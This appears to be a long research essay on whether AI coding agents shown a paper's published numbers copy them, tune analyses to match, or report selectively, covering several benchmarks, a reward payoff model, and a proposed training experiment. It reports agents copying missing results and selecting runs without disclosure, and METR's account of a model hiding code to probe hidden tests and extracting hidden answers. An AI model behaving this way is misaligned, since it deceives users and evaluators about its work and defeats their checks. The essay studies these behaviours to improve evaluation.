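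Those 18 matches are better evidence than a match after fifty training runs. A standard test on fixed data involves no random seed, so the right procedure gives the published figure exactly, apart from rounding. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.37 and the results of alternative analyses have a standard deviation of 0.3. A wrong alternative would round to 2.37 at most about 1.3 per cent of the time. Artner and colleagues were also trying to match the degrees of freedom and the *p* value, so they had probably found out what the original authors did. Trying alternatives until one gives the published number can be a good way to find the original procedure if the tolerance is tight and the reproducer reports the departure from the paper.

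Reproducers can also ask the original authors for help. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* describes a check of 25 psychology articles. At first, 16 of them contained at least one number that differed from the reproduced value by more than 10 per cent. The reproducers then contacted the authors. They eventually reproduced the target values in 9 articles without help and in 6 with it. The other 10 did not fully reproduce, mainly because the analysis was not clearly reported.

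Asking the authors is a much better way to settle an open choice than trying options until one matches. But in this study and an earlier one, *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, the reproducers asked because they had found a discrepancy. If they had misunderstood an analysis and still got a result near the published number, they would have had no reason to ask.

### Whether the bias follows the incentive

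Researchers who repeat a study do not always want to match its result. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that psychologists who repeat a famous experiment get more attention if they fail to replicate its result. They call the motivated pursuit of a negative result "null hacking".

Their example is a study in which Bryan and other colleagues had found that turnout rose when a survey just before an election asked people about "being a voter" instead of about "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this twice with new participants and reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalysed the second test using all 270 combinations of analysis choices that they considered reasonable. The "being a voter" wording significantly raised turnout in 137 of them, and the median estimate was an increase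 of 3.6 percentage points. When they randomly shuffled which participants had seen which wording, only 3.1 per cent of the shuffled data sets gave as many significant results.

Gerber's team had used 95 control variables, many of them closely related, such as records of voting in past elections. In every subset of the data, models with exactly those variables gave much lower estimates than any other models. Bryan and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of participants had an excessive influence on the estimate in the team's main model.

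This reanalysis shows that defensible-looking choices can produce a failure to replicate, but not that Gerber's team made those choices to get that result. Bryan and colleagues say they are not impartial, since Bryan led the original research, and their result also depends on their choices. Their simplest model gives a *p* value of 0.036, using a test that looks only for an increase. A test for a change in either direction would double this to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05. Of their 270 reasonable models, 133 showed no significant effect, so a researcher could have picked a respectable model to get whichever answer they wanted.

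The same freedom exists when researchers re-evaluate machine-learning results. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models that had been trained by reinforcement learning from one small DeepSeek model, and concluded that most were not meaningfully better than the original. They fixed their test conditions and averaged ten seeds on the smallest tests, which limits tuning in either direction. Even so, one of the models, STILL-3, averaged 34.7 per cent on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 for the original. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors if only the variation between seeds is counted, which many researchers would call significant. It is much less convincing if the small number of questions is also taken into account, and on the following year's test the gap was only 1.7 points. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on which sources of uncertainty one includes.

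A direct test of whether the bias follows the incentive would give different incentives to people or agents working on the same data. Fa and Culjak (2026) came close in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two AI agents data from the same health survey, and told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each reported what it had been told to find.

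Their numbers conflict less than this suggests. For every 10 nanomoles per litre of extra vitamin D, the first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on the depression scale. The second estimated a rise of 0.005, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found "no link" largely because its estimate was less precise. This is also only one pair of runs, and the agents had explicit instructions instead of a reward.

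An imprecise estimate is enough to report no effect, but matching a number requires a result within the tolerance. Noisy runs will eventually produce one. In the invented paper, a single try matches the wrong target with probability 0.061, and at least one of fifty tries does so with probability 0.96. Averaging enough seeds in each try to halve the spread of the results would lower those probabilities to 0.001 and 0.07. Someone who wants to match a wrong number therefore does better with many single runs than with a few careful averages.

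## Experiments on AI agents that can see the published number

Suppose again that a paper reports a score of 84.0 per cent when the true value is 82.0, and an agent reads the paper and tries to reproduce the score. The table lists four things the agent might do and the evidence that would reveal each.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Reports 84.0, although none of its runs gave that score | No calculation in its code leads to the number |
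| Tuning to the target | Changes open choices until a run gives 83.8 | The order of its runs and what it changed after each one |
| Selective reporting | Has results from 80 to 83.8 and reports only 83.8 | Runs in its log that are missing from its report |
| Reporting disagreement | Reports 82.0 and says that it does not match | A task on which claiming a match would be wrong |

In tuning, the target influences which set-up the agent tries next, whereas in selective reporting it influences only which finished results the agent passes on. The two often occur together and can produce the same report.

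An agent that reports the published number may have copied it, tuned its analysis to reach it, or selected the run that matched it. It may also have worked faithfully on a paper whose number is right. To tell which happened, researchers need a full record of the agent's runs or a task on which the published number is wrong.

### Questions the data cannot answer

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) included ten tasks on which the published number is the wrong answer. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. An agent can complete 211 of these. To select them, the researchers ran each paper's original code by hand three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. The other ten tasks ask for results that nobody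 can reproduce from the released materials.

One paper measured how many people cheated on a survey in Germany and in the United States, but its authors released only the German data. Under the question's instructions for missing data, an agent asked for the American figure should answer "No Data".

Alizadeh and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither could search the web. The agents first worked from anonymised data and code, then did the same tasks with the published paper in the folder, and finally with the paper and an instruction to prefer analyses that matched it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. The figures for the possible tasks were calculated from the published rates for all tasks and for the impossible ones.

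| What the agent had | Claude Code, 211 possible tasks | Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | Codex, 211 possible tasks | Codex, 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.1 | 100 | 60.3 | 100 |
| Data, code and paper | 96.0 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 90.0 |
| Data, code, paper and instruction | 95.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 |

Across all 221 tasks, giving the agents the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy from 93.4 to 94.5 per cent and Codex's from 62.1 to 65.4 per cent. But on the impossible tasks, both agents recognised less reliably that the data were missing, which they had always done without the paper.

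The agents could not have calculated the missing results, so any number they gave for them was copied or made up. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. The wording of the questions may have encouraged copying. A question that begins "Based on Figure 5" means the figure that the code should draw, but an agent with the paper open could look at the published Figure 5 instead. This explanation is weaker for Claude Code, which copied more than Codex even though its standing instructions, unlike Codex's, told it to answer strictly from its own outputs.

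These results come from a very small sample. Each agent attempted the ten tasks three times, so 63.3 per cent is 19 correct attempts out of 30. Claude Code's 11 wrong answers could come from as few as four tasks, and Codex's three from just one. The results show that an agent can stop reporting missing data once it has the paper, but not how often this would happen elsewhere or whether Claude Code is more prone to it than Codex.

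### An instruction to prefer matching results

In the last condition, Alizadeh and colleagues wrote to the agents as the project's principal investigator and presented an instruction to tune as a request for good scientific practice. They said the project needed to report uncertainty accurately and transparently, then told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the analyses in the paper.

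Alizadeh and colleagues explain the danger with an invented case in which the released code gives an effect of 0.12 but the paper reports 0.18. An agent that follows the message could change the control variables or drop part of the sample until it gets 0.18, and then describe its work as a robustness check.

Their benchmark could not detect an agent that tunes its result to the published answer. On every possible task, the original code gives that answer, so an agent that runs the code faithfully gets the same result. Also, only 89 of the 221 tasks require an estimate that an agent could tune in this way. In most of the others, the agent must determine which item in a plot has the highest value, or whether an effect is significant.

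Copying also counts as success on the possible tasks, which makes Codex's improvement hard to interpret. With the instruction, its accuracy on them rose from 64.2 to 74.8 per cent, and the share of all tasks on which it failed to produce an answer fell from 12.2 to 0.5 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that having a goal made Codex keep working through errors. But it could also have improved in this way by taking answers from the paper when it couldn't get the code to run. Codex gave a number in 12 of its 30 attempts at the impossible tasks, so it probably copied some answers on the possible ones too.

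Alizadeh and colleagues write that the instruction made both agents abandon correct answers on the impossible tasks, but they use a different baseline for each agent. Codex's score fell from 90 per cent with the paper alone to 60 per cent with the instruction. Claude Code's reported fall from 100 to 70 per cent is measured from its score without the paper. Access to the paper alone lowered Claude Code's score to 63.3 per cent, and adding the instruction raised it slightly, by two attempts out of 30. The instruction therefore did visible harm only to Codex.

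To test directly for tuning, researchers could give agents a copy of the paper with one number changed. If the original code produces 0.12 and the altered paper has 0.18, an agent that reports 0.18 must have copied or tuned, and researchers could tell which from its log. They could give other agents a copy with 0.06 and measure how far the results follow the number, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with numbers from a wheel of fortune. Neither Alizadeh and colleagues nor the other researchers in this section ran that test.

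### Testing whether agents remember the papers

An agent may know the published number even without the paper in its folder, because its model may have been trained on the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles, authors' names and result files from the materials, then asked the agents to identify the paper each set came from.

Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5 per cent of the 54 papers, the authors for 20.4 per cent, the journal for 27.8 per cent and the year for 48.1 per cent. It got all four right for six papers, while Codex did so for none and usually answered that it did not know. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the agents' results on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code was correct on 93.3 per cent of tasks from the older papers and 96.2 per cent from the newer ones, while Codex scored 62.9 and 62.5 per cent.

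These checks make it unlikely that memory explains most of the agents' success, since an agent that relied on memory should have done worse on the newer papers. They can't rule out memory for individual results, because an agent might fail to name a paper and still find one number more familiar than another. The agents also recognised six of the 54 papers, which is not a negligible share.

A comparison on an older benchmark suggests that agents can score higher when they recognise a paper. CORE-Bench includes 28 social science papers, and its standard version leaves titles and authors' names visible. Claude Code and Codex both answered all 54 tasks correctly in that version. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed the names, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent and Codex's to 76.5 per cent. The researchers think the agents may have retrieved or inferred answers from the identifying details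 instead of running the analysis.

Most of Codex's loss came from tasks on which it no longer produced an answer. The names may have let it answer without getting the code to work. Removing them may also have broken some scripts, which often refer to folders named after authors or papers.

### Hiding the published numbers

In early versions of the system described in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), the agents could see the published results and often copied them directly. Kohler and colleagues hid the results to prevent this, and to stop agents from rewriting their code until it gave the exact published figures.

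In the final version, one AI model reads the paper and describes its data and methods without giving any results. Another copies the layout of each table, and the system blanks out every number and every star marking a significant result. The agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data. It must fill in the tables with its own code, without seeing the paper or the authors' code. The agent can therefore see its own results but not the published ones, which is the reverse of a blind analysis in physics.

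The paper and the original code were still on the same computer, outside the agent's folder, so Kohler and colleagues checked the runs for forbidden access in two ways. A program listed every file path and web address in an agent's log, and an AI model also read the log. The model flagged too many cases, so the researchers inspected the serious ones themselves and repeated any run in which an agent had broken the rules.

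The other audit looked for numbers that an agent had typed into its code as results instead of calculating them. It classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as suspect to some degree. The clean runs had an average grade of 3.03 out of 5, and the suspect runs 2.55. If agents had been typing in published results they remembered, the suspect runs should have scored higher. The comparison is only rough, because agents may be more likely to make up numbers when a paper is hard to reproduce.

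Kohler and colleagues tested seven AI agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, on 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication had already reproduced these papers with the original code. The study looked mainly at regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. The agents got the direction of the effect right for 75 to 91 per cent of the coefficients they produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68 per cent.

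The best combination was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program. More than 80 per cent of its coefficients lay within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual 95 per cent range. The strongest agents matched more than 40 per cent of coefficients exactly after rounding. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best combination failed to produce about one in seven, and counting those as misses would lower its 80 per cent to roughly 70.

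An exact match from an agent that has not seen the published number is much better evidence than one from an agent that has, because it shows that the description and the data are enough to recover the number. However, an agent that can't see the number cannot report disagreement, because it doesn't know what the paper claims. Kohler and colleagues compare its result with the published one afterwards. Their design measures how well agents work when they can't copy the number or tune their analysis to match it, but it cannot show how an honest agent would behave if it could see the number.

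### Why masked results differ from published ones

The original code gives the published numbers for all 48 papers, so a mismatch needn't mean that the published number is wrong. An AI model compared the agents' code with the original code to find where they diverged. In this comparison, the most common cause was that the paper left out or misstated something the code did, followed by mistakes by the agents. Other causes were missing data and errors in the description that the system had extracted from the paper.

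These shares are uncertain. People checked 53 of the divergences and agreed that 49 were real. Of those 49, they confirmed the stated cause for 33, judged it wrong for six and were unsure about ten. When Kohler and colleagues had a different model assign the causes for 334 divergences, the share attributed to the agents rose from 32.6 to 44.6 per cent.

One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200. An agent that could see the published table could have tried both codes and kept the one that matched. This would have given it the right code, just as matching helped people in Artner and colleagues' study recover undescribed procedures. If the agent also had twenty other choices to adjust, a match would be much weaker evidence that any one choice was right.

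Repeated runs suggest how much room there is for such adjustment. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on each of 20 papers. In 25 to 32 per cent of the comparisons between two runs of the same agent, the results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. The agents had the same description and data each time, and the variation was not deliberate. A user who could see the published number could therefore run the same agent several times and keep the closest result, without telling it to tune its analysis. The calculation of repeated tries shows that such a match would be weak evidence.

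### Conclusions that follow an assigned belief

Researchers need to follow an agent from one analysis to the next to see tuning as it happens. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded every model their agents fitted. They assigned each agent a belief about the question, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously with its best statistical judgement. They did not give the agents a published number to match.

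Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on four questions. The other three questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

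On all four questions, the agents reported results that followed their assigned beliefs. For immigration, 42 human research teams had earlier analysed the same survey data. The effects reported by teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by 0.028 on average. The difference between agents with opposing beliefs was 0.020, about 72 per cent as large.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents' average results still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their beliefs, two fifths of the gap in the real data. Since there was no effect to find, the agents' choices must have produced this difference.

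In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly the same results after the first round. The gap between them grew from round to round as they tried different kinds of model, and grew again when each agent chose which result to report. The first increase resembles tuning to a target and the second is selective reporting, but someone reading only the final reports could not have told the two apart.

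The choice between two defensible measures of immigration was especially important. Models based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, while models based on the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with a favourable view of immigration used the number arriving more often, and the number already living there less often, than agents with the opposite view.

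Two agents also reacted differently to almost the same early result, a small negative effect from a simple model that pooled all the countries. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded it as a consistent finding. The agent with the opposite belief suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and planned to correct for them. This looks like asymmetric error search, since only the agent with the unwelcome result looked for a fault. However, across all the models in the experiment, correcting for differences between countries made a positive effect less likely, so the agent's correction was not a trick to get a positive answer.

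Miao and colleagues based their comparisons on the 137 of 160 reports in which an AI reviewer found no major errors. They also had 40 of the reports each reviewed by three people with doctoral-level training in statistics, and 31 passed by a majority. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so "defensible" is a loose standard here. But reports from both sides passed at similar rates, so ordinary review would not have caught the bias.

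It is less clear whether the agents were biased in the way a scientist with a strong opinion is. An agent told what it believes may play the part and write what a person with that belief would write, though the motive hardly matters to someone who relies on the report. The experiment also required 100 models and a single final choice, which gave the belief many chances to have an effect. An agent with no assigned belief and one analysis to run would have far less opportunity to drift.

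This may help explain why other researchers found weaker effects. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while a hint about the desired direction shifted the estimates only modestly. Alizadeh and colleagues describe similar findings by Samuel Asher and others, whose agents usually behaved consistently under normal prompts but could change their behaviour when the prompt presented trying many specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, too, a stated belief had almost no effect in the first round.

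Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect selective analysis. They collected 4,392 of the agents' immigration models that had passed review, and use an *m*-value to measure how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of those models. An *m*-value of 0.05 means that 5 per cent of the models gave a result at least as extreme, in either direction. Building the collection cost about 100 dollars.

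The *m*-value helps find results that someone has pushed to the edge of what the data allow, but it would often miss results tuned to match a published number. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' models gave *z* statistics (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) between −5.3 and 2.9. If a paper wrongly reported a *z* of 1, an agent could search until it matched, and its result would look typical. A reader would need a record of the agent's earlier attempts to detect the tuning.

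### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A record of an agent's runs is useful only if someone can connect it to the report. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that AI agents wrote for a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge found only 21 of the 135 papers to be honest accounts of the work.

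Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the claims without proper support used a number that existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Only a minority had no source at all, so fabrication, as commentators have tended to describe such failures, was usually the wrong description.

Copying and misattribution therefore require different checks. The audit by Kohler and colleagues, which looks for results with no calculation behind them, would catch a copied number but accept one that the agent had calculated in another run. Searching the agent's files for the reported value also works badly, because it accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

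In a reproduction, this kind of error could easily be mistaken for a match with the published number. For example, an agent might get 81.1 per cent with the described method and 83.8 after several changes, then report 83.8 as the result of the described method. That claim would be false, even though the agent did get 83.8 and the log would show it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether the words around a number point to the right entry in the agent's files. People judged 78 of 85 claims it certified to be traceable. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims it checked, and most of the others were also traceable. A failed check is therefore a reason for a person to examine the claim, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

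An agent with hundreds of result files can misattribute a number by accident, simply by picking the wrong file. Counting how many of these errors improve the agent's result, as Rosenthal did with human observers' errors, would show whether they tend to go in that direction. The AI judge's standard is also open to question, because a different model passed twice as many papers when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had it grade 30 of them under the same rules.

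They also summarise a clearer case of selection, from Owen's 2026 study InnovationEval. Its agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. These agents were trying to get a high score and had no published number to match, but the same procedure would also work for matching one.

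### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Some evidence does not show agents favouring the result they want. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, but not the papers or their findings. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They knew that reviewers would grade their work by the standards of a leading conference, so they had a reason to produce impressive results.

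Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records and all the code that the agents had saved. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. They were surprised to find that the agents instead started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

One agent was studying how to control the "personality" of a language model. It had planned to show that traits trained in one setting carry over to others, but gave up the claim after an early test found no sign of this. Later it compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and accepted the result even though it overturned the main claim of its paper. Near the end it spent nine hours testing a new method and recorded that it failed.

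The other agent was looking for a way to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. It tried several ideas without success and decided to write a paper reporting a negative result. A test on a second model then briefly seemed to reverse that conclusion. The agent checked the statistics and found an error, so the negative result stood. The correction was apparently valid, but it does not show that the agent checked results that agreed with its conclusion just as closely.

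Viet Nguyen and David Africa, who had worked on the original papers, rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the negative conclusions rested on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on unfamiliar data, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no such signal exists. Africa thought the results of the personality study clearly came from choices made after the fact. An agent that drops a claim after one weak test is not hiding anything, but it may be taking the quickest way to finish. If asked to reproduce a published number, it might wrongly report that the number does not reproduce.

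The evidence is also limited to two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots and one a check with a different model. The agents had no target value, so Kirgis and colleagues could not have observed them copying a published number or tuning their results to match one. They had the full records, so they could have observed selective reporting, but they found none.

The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested knew the published number, but in most runs they did not claim to have reproduced it. Some of these runs must have failed before producing a result, so not all of them are cases of an agent honestly reporting a different number. None of the agents in these experiments learned from the outcome, and rewarding agents during training for matching the published number could change how often they admit a mismatch.

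## What a reward for matching would teach an agent

A match reward pays an agent 1 for a result within the tolerance and 0 for anything else, including an accurate report that the published number does not reproduce. Suppose that each try costs *c*, because the developer deducts something for computing time, and matches with probability *p*. One more try then adds *p* − *c* to the expected reward, so it pays whenever *c* is less than *p*. If the tries are independent, a failed one doesn't change this comparison. An agent that maximises its reward therefore keeps going until it gets a match or reaches its limit of *n* tries. Its expected reward is

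(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) × (1 − *c*/*p*).

The first factor is the chance of a match, and the second allows for the cost of the tries.

In the invented paper with a true value of 82.0, a single run had a 0.38 probability of matching a correct target and a 0.061 probability of matching the wrong target, 84.0. The table gives the expected reward for three ways of working if each run reduces the reward by 0.01.

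| Way of working | Correct target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Do one run and report it | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Do ten runs and report their mean | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Do up to fifty runs and report the first match | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Of the three methods, averaging ten runs is the best way to find out that 84.0 is wrong, but it earns the least when the target is wrong. Tuning earns the most whether the target is correct or wrong. It loses its advantage on a correct target if the first honest run is certain to match, as it should be when someone reruns fixed code on fixed data. An agent that copies 84.0 from the paper earns even more than one that tunes, because it gets 1 without running anything, unless somebody checks where the number came from.

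A higher penalty per run, *c*, can make further tries lower the agent's expected reward. But once the agent stops, an accurate report of disagreement still earns no more reward than an empty file, so no value of *c* gives the agent an incentive to report disagreement.

### From payment to habit

Training can select the behaviour that earns more reward even if the agent never works out these sums. *Agent-R² (2026)* describes a training run for office tasks that rewarded only outcomes. A second model scored each finished piece of work against a list of requirements and reference files, and the developers added no penalty for faulty tool calls. They used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the above-average ones more likely in future.

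Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to reproduce a target of 84.0, which is wrong, and earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In seven attempts it honestly reports about 82, and in one it tunes until it gets 83.8, which counts as a match. The average reward is 1/8, so the tuned attempt scores 7/8 above average and each honest one scores 1/8 below. Training then makes tuning more likely and honest reports less likely. If the agent reports disagreement in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and comparing them reinforces nothing. Rewarding matches can therefore amplify tuning only after the agent has tuned in some attempt.

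Honest attempts that match a correct target also receive the reward, so the effect of training depends on how often faithful work misses the target. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, it missed about as often as it matched. They classed 72 of 400 runs as reproductions and 76 as faithful runs whose results fell outside the tolerance. They could not tell how many of the misses came from agents' mistakes rather than differences in seeds or hardware. Under a simple match reward, none of the 76 runs would receive anything, though an agent that kept tuning until it reached the target number would receive the full reward.

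The agents in those tests searched for a match less persistently than the payoff model predicts. Unsuccessful runs used an average of only 29 per cent of their computing allowance. However, the agents had not been trained with a reward for matching, which would favour attempts that carried on.

Salunkhe and colleagues also cite MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild a program by observing its behaviour. The agents submitted their work once the visible tests passed, and 97.4 per cent of runs used less than half the available text budget. Ernest Lawrence similarly described physicists who stop looking for faults when they reach the accepted value.

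### How existing tests score agreement

In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared agents' answers with the output of each paper's code, so a wrong number in the paper could not become the target. They ran the code for each of 90 papers three times by hand. An agent had to run the same code and answer questions about its output, and it passed a task only if every answer was right.

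When results varied between runs, they accepted any answer inside a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run's result 95 per cent of the time. With three runs, the usual formula puts the limits almost five standard deviations either side of the mean, so runs of 81.6, 82.0 and 82.4 would give a range of about 80 to 84. This wide margin affected only the 17 of 181 questions whose results varied.

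Siegel and colleagues left out irreproducible papers because they wanted to test whether agents could run the code, whatever the paper claimed. That makes the scoring fair, but an agent working on these tasks never has a good reason to report that a result does not reproduce.

In PaperBench, agents write code from scratch for 20 machine-learning papers. The original authors helped to check the scoring criteria, according to the acknowledgements in *PaperBench (2025)*. *What Makes AI Research Replicable? (2025)* describes the criteria as a tree of weighted yes-or-no items, which a language model marks and combines into a score. Some items concern the code, and others whether running it gives the paper's results.

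This reduces the reward for tuning without reversing it. If the result-match items carry a fifth of the weight, an honest run that disagrees with the paper can still earn 0.8, and a match adds only 0.2. Another try is then worthwhile when *c* is below 0.2*p*. For the wrong target in the invented paper, *c* must be below about 0.012 per run, compared with 0.061 under the simple match reward. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test, doesn't run the code or check results. It gives agents no reason to tune, but it also can't show whether their code reproduces anything.

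RECLAIM, the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, is closer to a match reward, since the agent knows the target and has to match it. A model audits the run and gives a score of zero if it finds that the agent copied the number or typed it into the code. In nine of the 400 runs, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number that came with the released materials. Even with this audit, an agent can do many genuine runs and report the one that matches.

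An agent that reports a missing file also gets no credit in RECLAIM. This is reasonable because Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the necessary files were available. If a developer used the same rule to train agents on unchecked papers, an agent that correctly reported missing data would get no credit.

All three are tests, although a developer could use their scores as rewards. Siegel and colleagues set aside 45 of their 90 papers for training, but they improved their agent by changing its prompts and tools. Of the systems described so far, Faraday comes closest to being trained on a reward for matching, though its developers hid the published figure and did not reward likeness alone.

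### Models that exploit the scorer

Some current models already look for ways to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

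METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer, which is much like copying a published number.

The model's measured ability depended mainly on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, because few long tasks were left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

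This shows that a capable model will exploit a scorer, but METR did not trace the behaviour to a particular reward in training. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend is usually called reward hacking, and the problem is older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a METR post from June 2025, *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. They also cite ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, which uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. The contradictory test corresponds to a wrong target value, but ImpossibleBench measures finished models and does not show how they came to behave that way.

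An agent could exploit published numbers in a similar way. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* warns that an agent may count a figure as replicated when it has copied the figure from the paper's source files, or drawn one to match without implementing the method.

### A training experiment that would settle the matter

None of the work described here involved training agents with rewards for matching deliberately wrong targets. The altered-paper test suggested earlier would show only how an already trained agent behaves. To find out what agents learn from the reward, researchers would also have to alter numbers during training and compare several copies of the same model.

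They could start with papers whose code runs quickly, and run each analysis many times to establish its true average and standard deviation. They would then need four copies of one model:

- The first copy gets no further training.
- The second trains on a match reward, and every target is correct.
- The third trains on the same reward, but a fifth of the targets are two standard deviations too high or too low.
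- The fourth trains on the same mixture of targets as the third, but earns its reward for reporting a value close to the true average, whatever the paper says.

All four copies would then work on new papers, some with correct numbers and others with numbers shifted by two or ten standard deviations. An agent can reach a number two standard deviations away by tuning, but one that reports a number ten away has almost certainly copied it. The researchers would measure how far the reported results move per unit of shift in the target. A value of 0 would mean that the agents ignored the target, and 1 that they followed it completely. The same measure comes to 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

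If the third copy followed the targets more closely than the fourth, the match reward would be responsible, because it would be the only difference between them. The second copy matters most in practice because a developer might try to avoid the problem by removing wrong targets from the training tasks. This would fail if the second copy had also learnt to follow the published number. If neither the second nor the third copy followed it more closely than the untrained one, the payoff model would have overstated the danger, at least for the AI model and amount of training tested.

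The researchers would need about 80 altered papers for each copy to detect a fall in honest reports of disagreement from 80 to 60 per cent. Runs in RECLAIM cost an average of $12.21, so 320 test runs would cost about $3,900. One training pass through 1,000 tasks, the number used for reinforcement learning in *Agent-R²*, would cost about $98,000 per model with eight attempts at each task. Using analyses that finish in minutes would cut this considerably.

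### How far physicists resemble these agents

Physicists could gain from disagreeing with a published value, because overturning an accepted constant can make a physicist's reputation. Bearden's 1931 value for the electron charge was far above Millikan's. Fa and Culjak observe that scientific publishing still favours results that look new or statistically significant. In the payoff model, this incentive adds a reward for disagreement that survives scrutiny. The match reward sets that added reward to zero.

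The physicists whose results clustered around a wrong value for the speed of light had something to gain by reporting a different one. An agent rewarded only for matching published results gains nothing by disagreeing, so its incentive to agree is more one-sided. But the physicists also had reasons to trust the accepted value and could expect embarrassment if they challenged it mistakenly. A developer can change an agent's reward much more easily than anyone could have changed those pressures.

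The number of tries differs even more. Pease and Pearson took readings for two years to produce one published value for the speed of light. Fa and Culjak point out that human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce. A physicist with one apparatus could hardly repeat the whole experiment until a result matched a wrong target by chance. An agent can do this by changing the random seed, for a few dollars a run, so the history of physics probably understates how often deliberate tuning would succeed.

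Physicists eventually corrected their values using new methods, such as X-ray measurements and radar. A reproduction can't be checked in quite the same way, because its right answer is the number given by the method in the paper. Other people can write new code for that method, but if their agents run on the same model, the agents may fill the gaps in the paper in the same way. Their results could then agree because of a shared error, like those of five laboratories using the same wrong viscosity.

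Coding agents run by different users do not always agree. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants in a public challenge used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference in 19 days. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Unlike a reward for matching, the challenge gave as many points for a documented failure as for a success.

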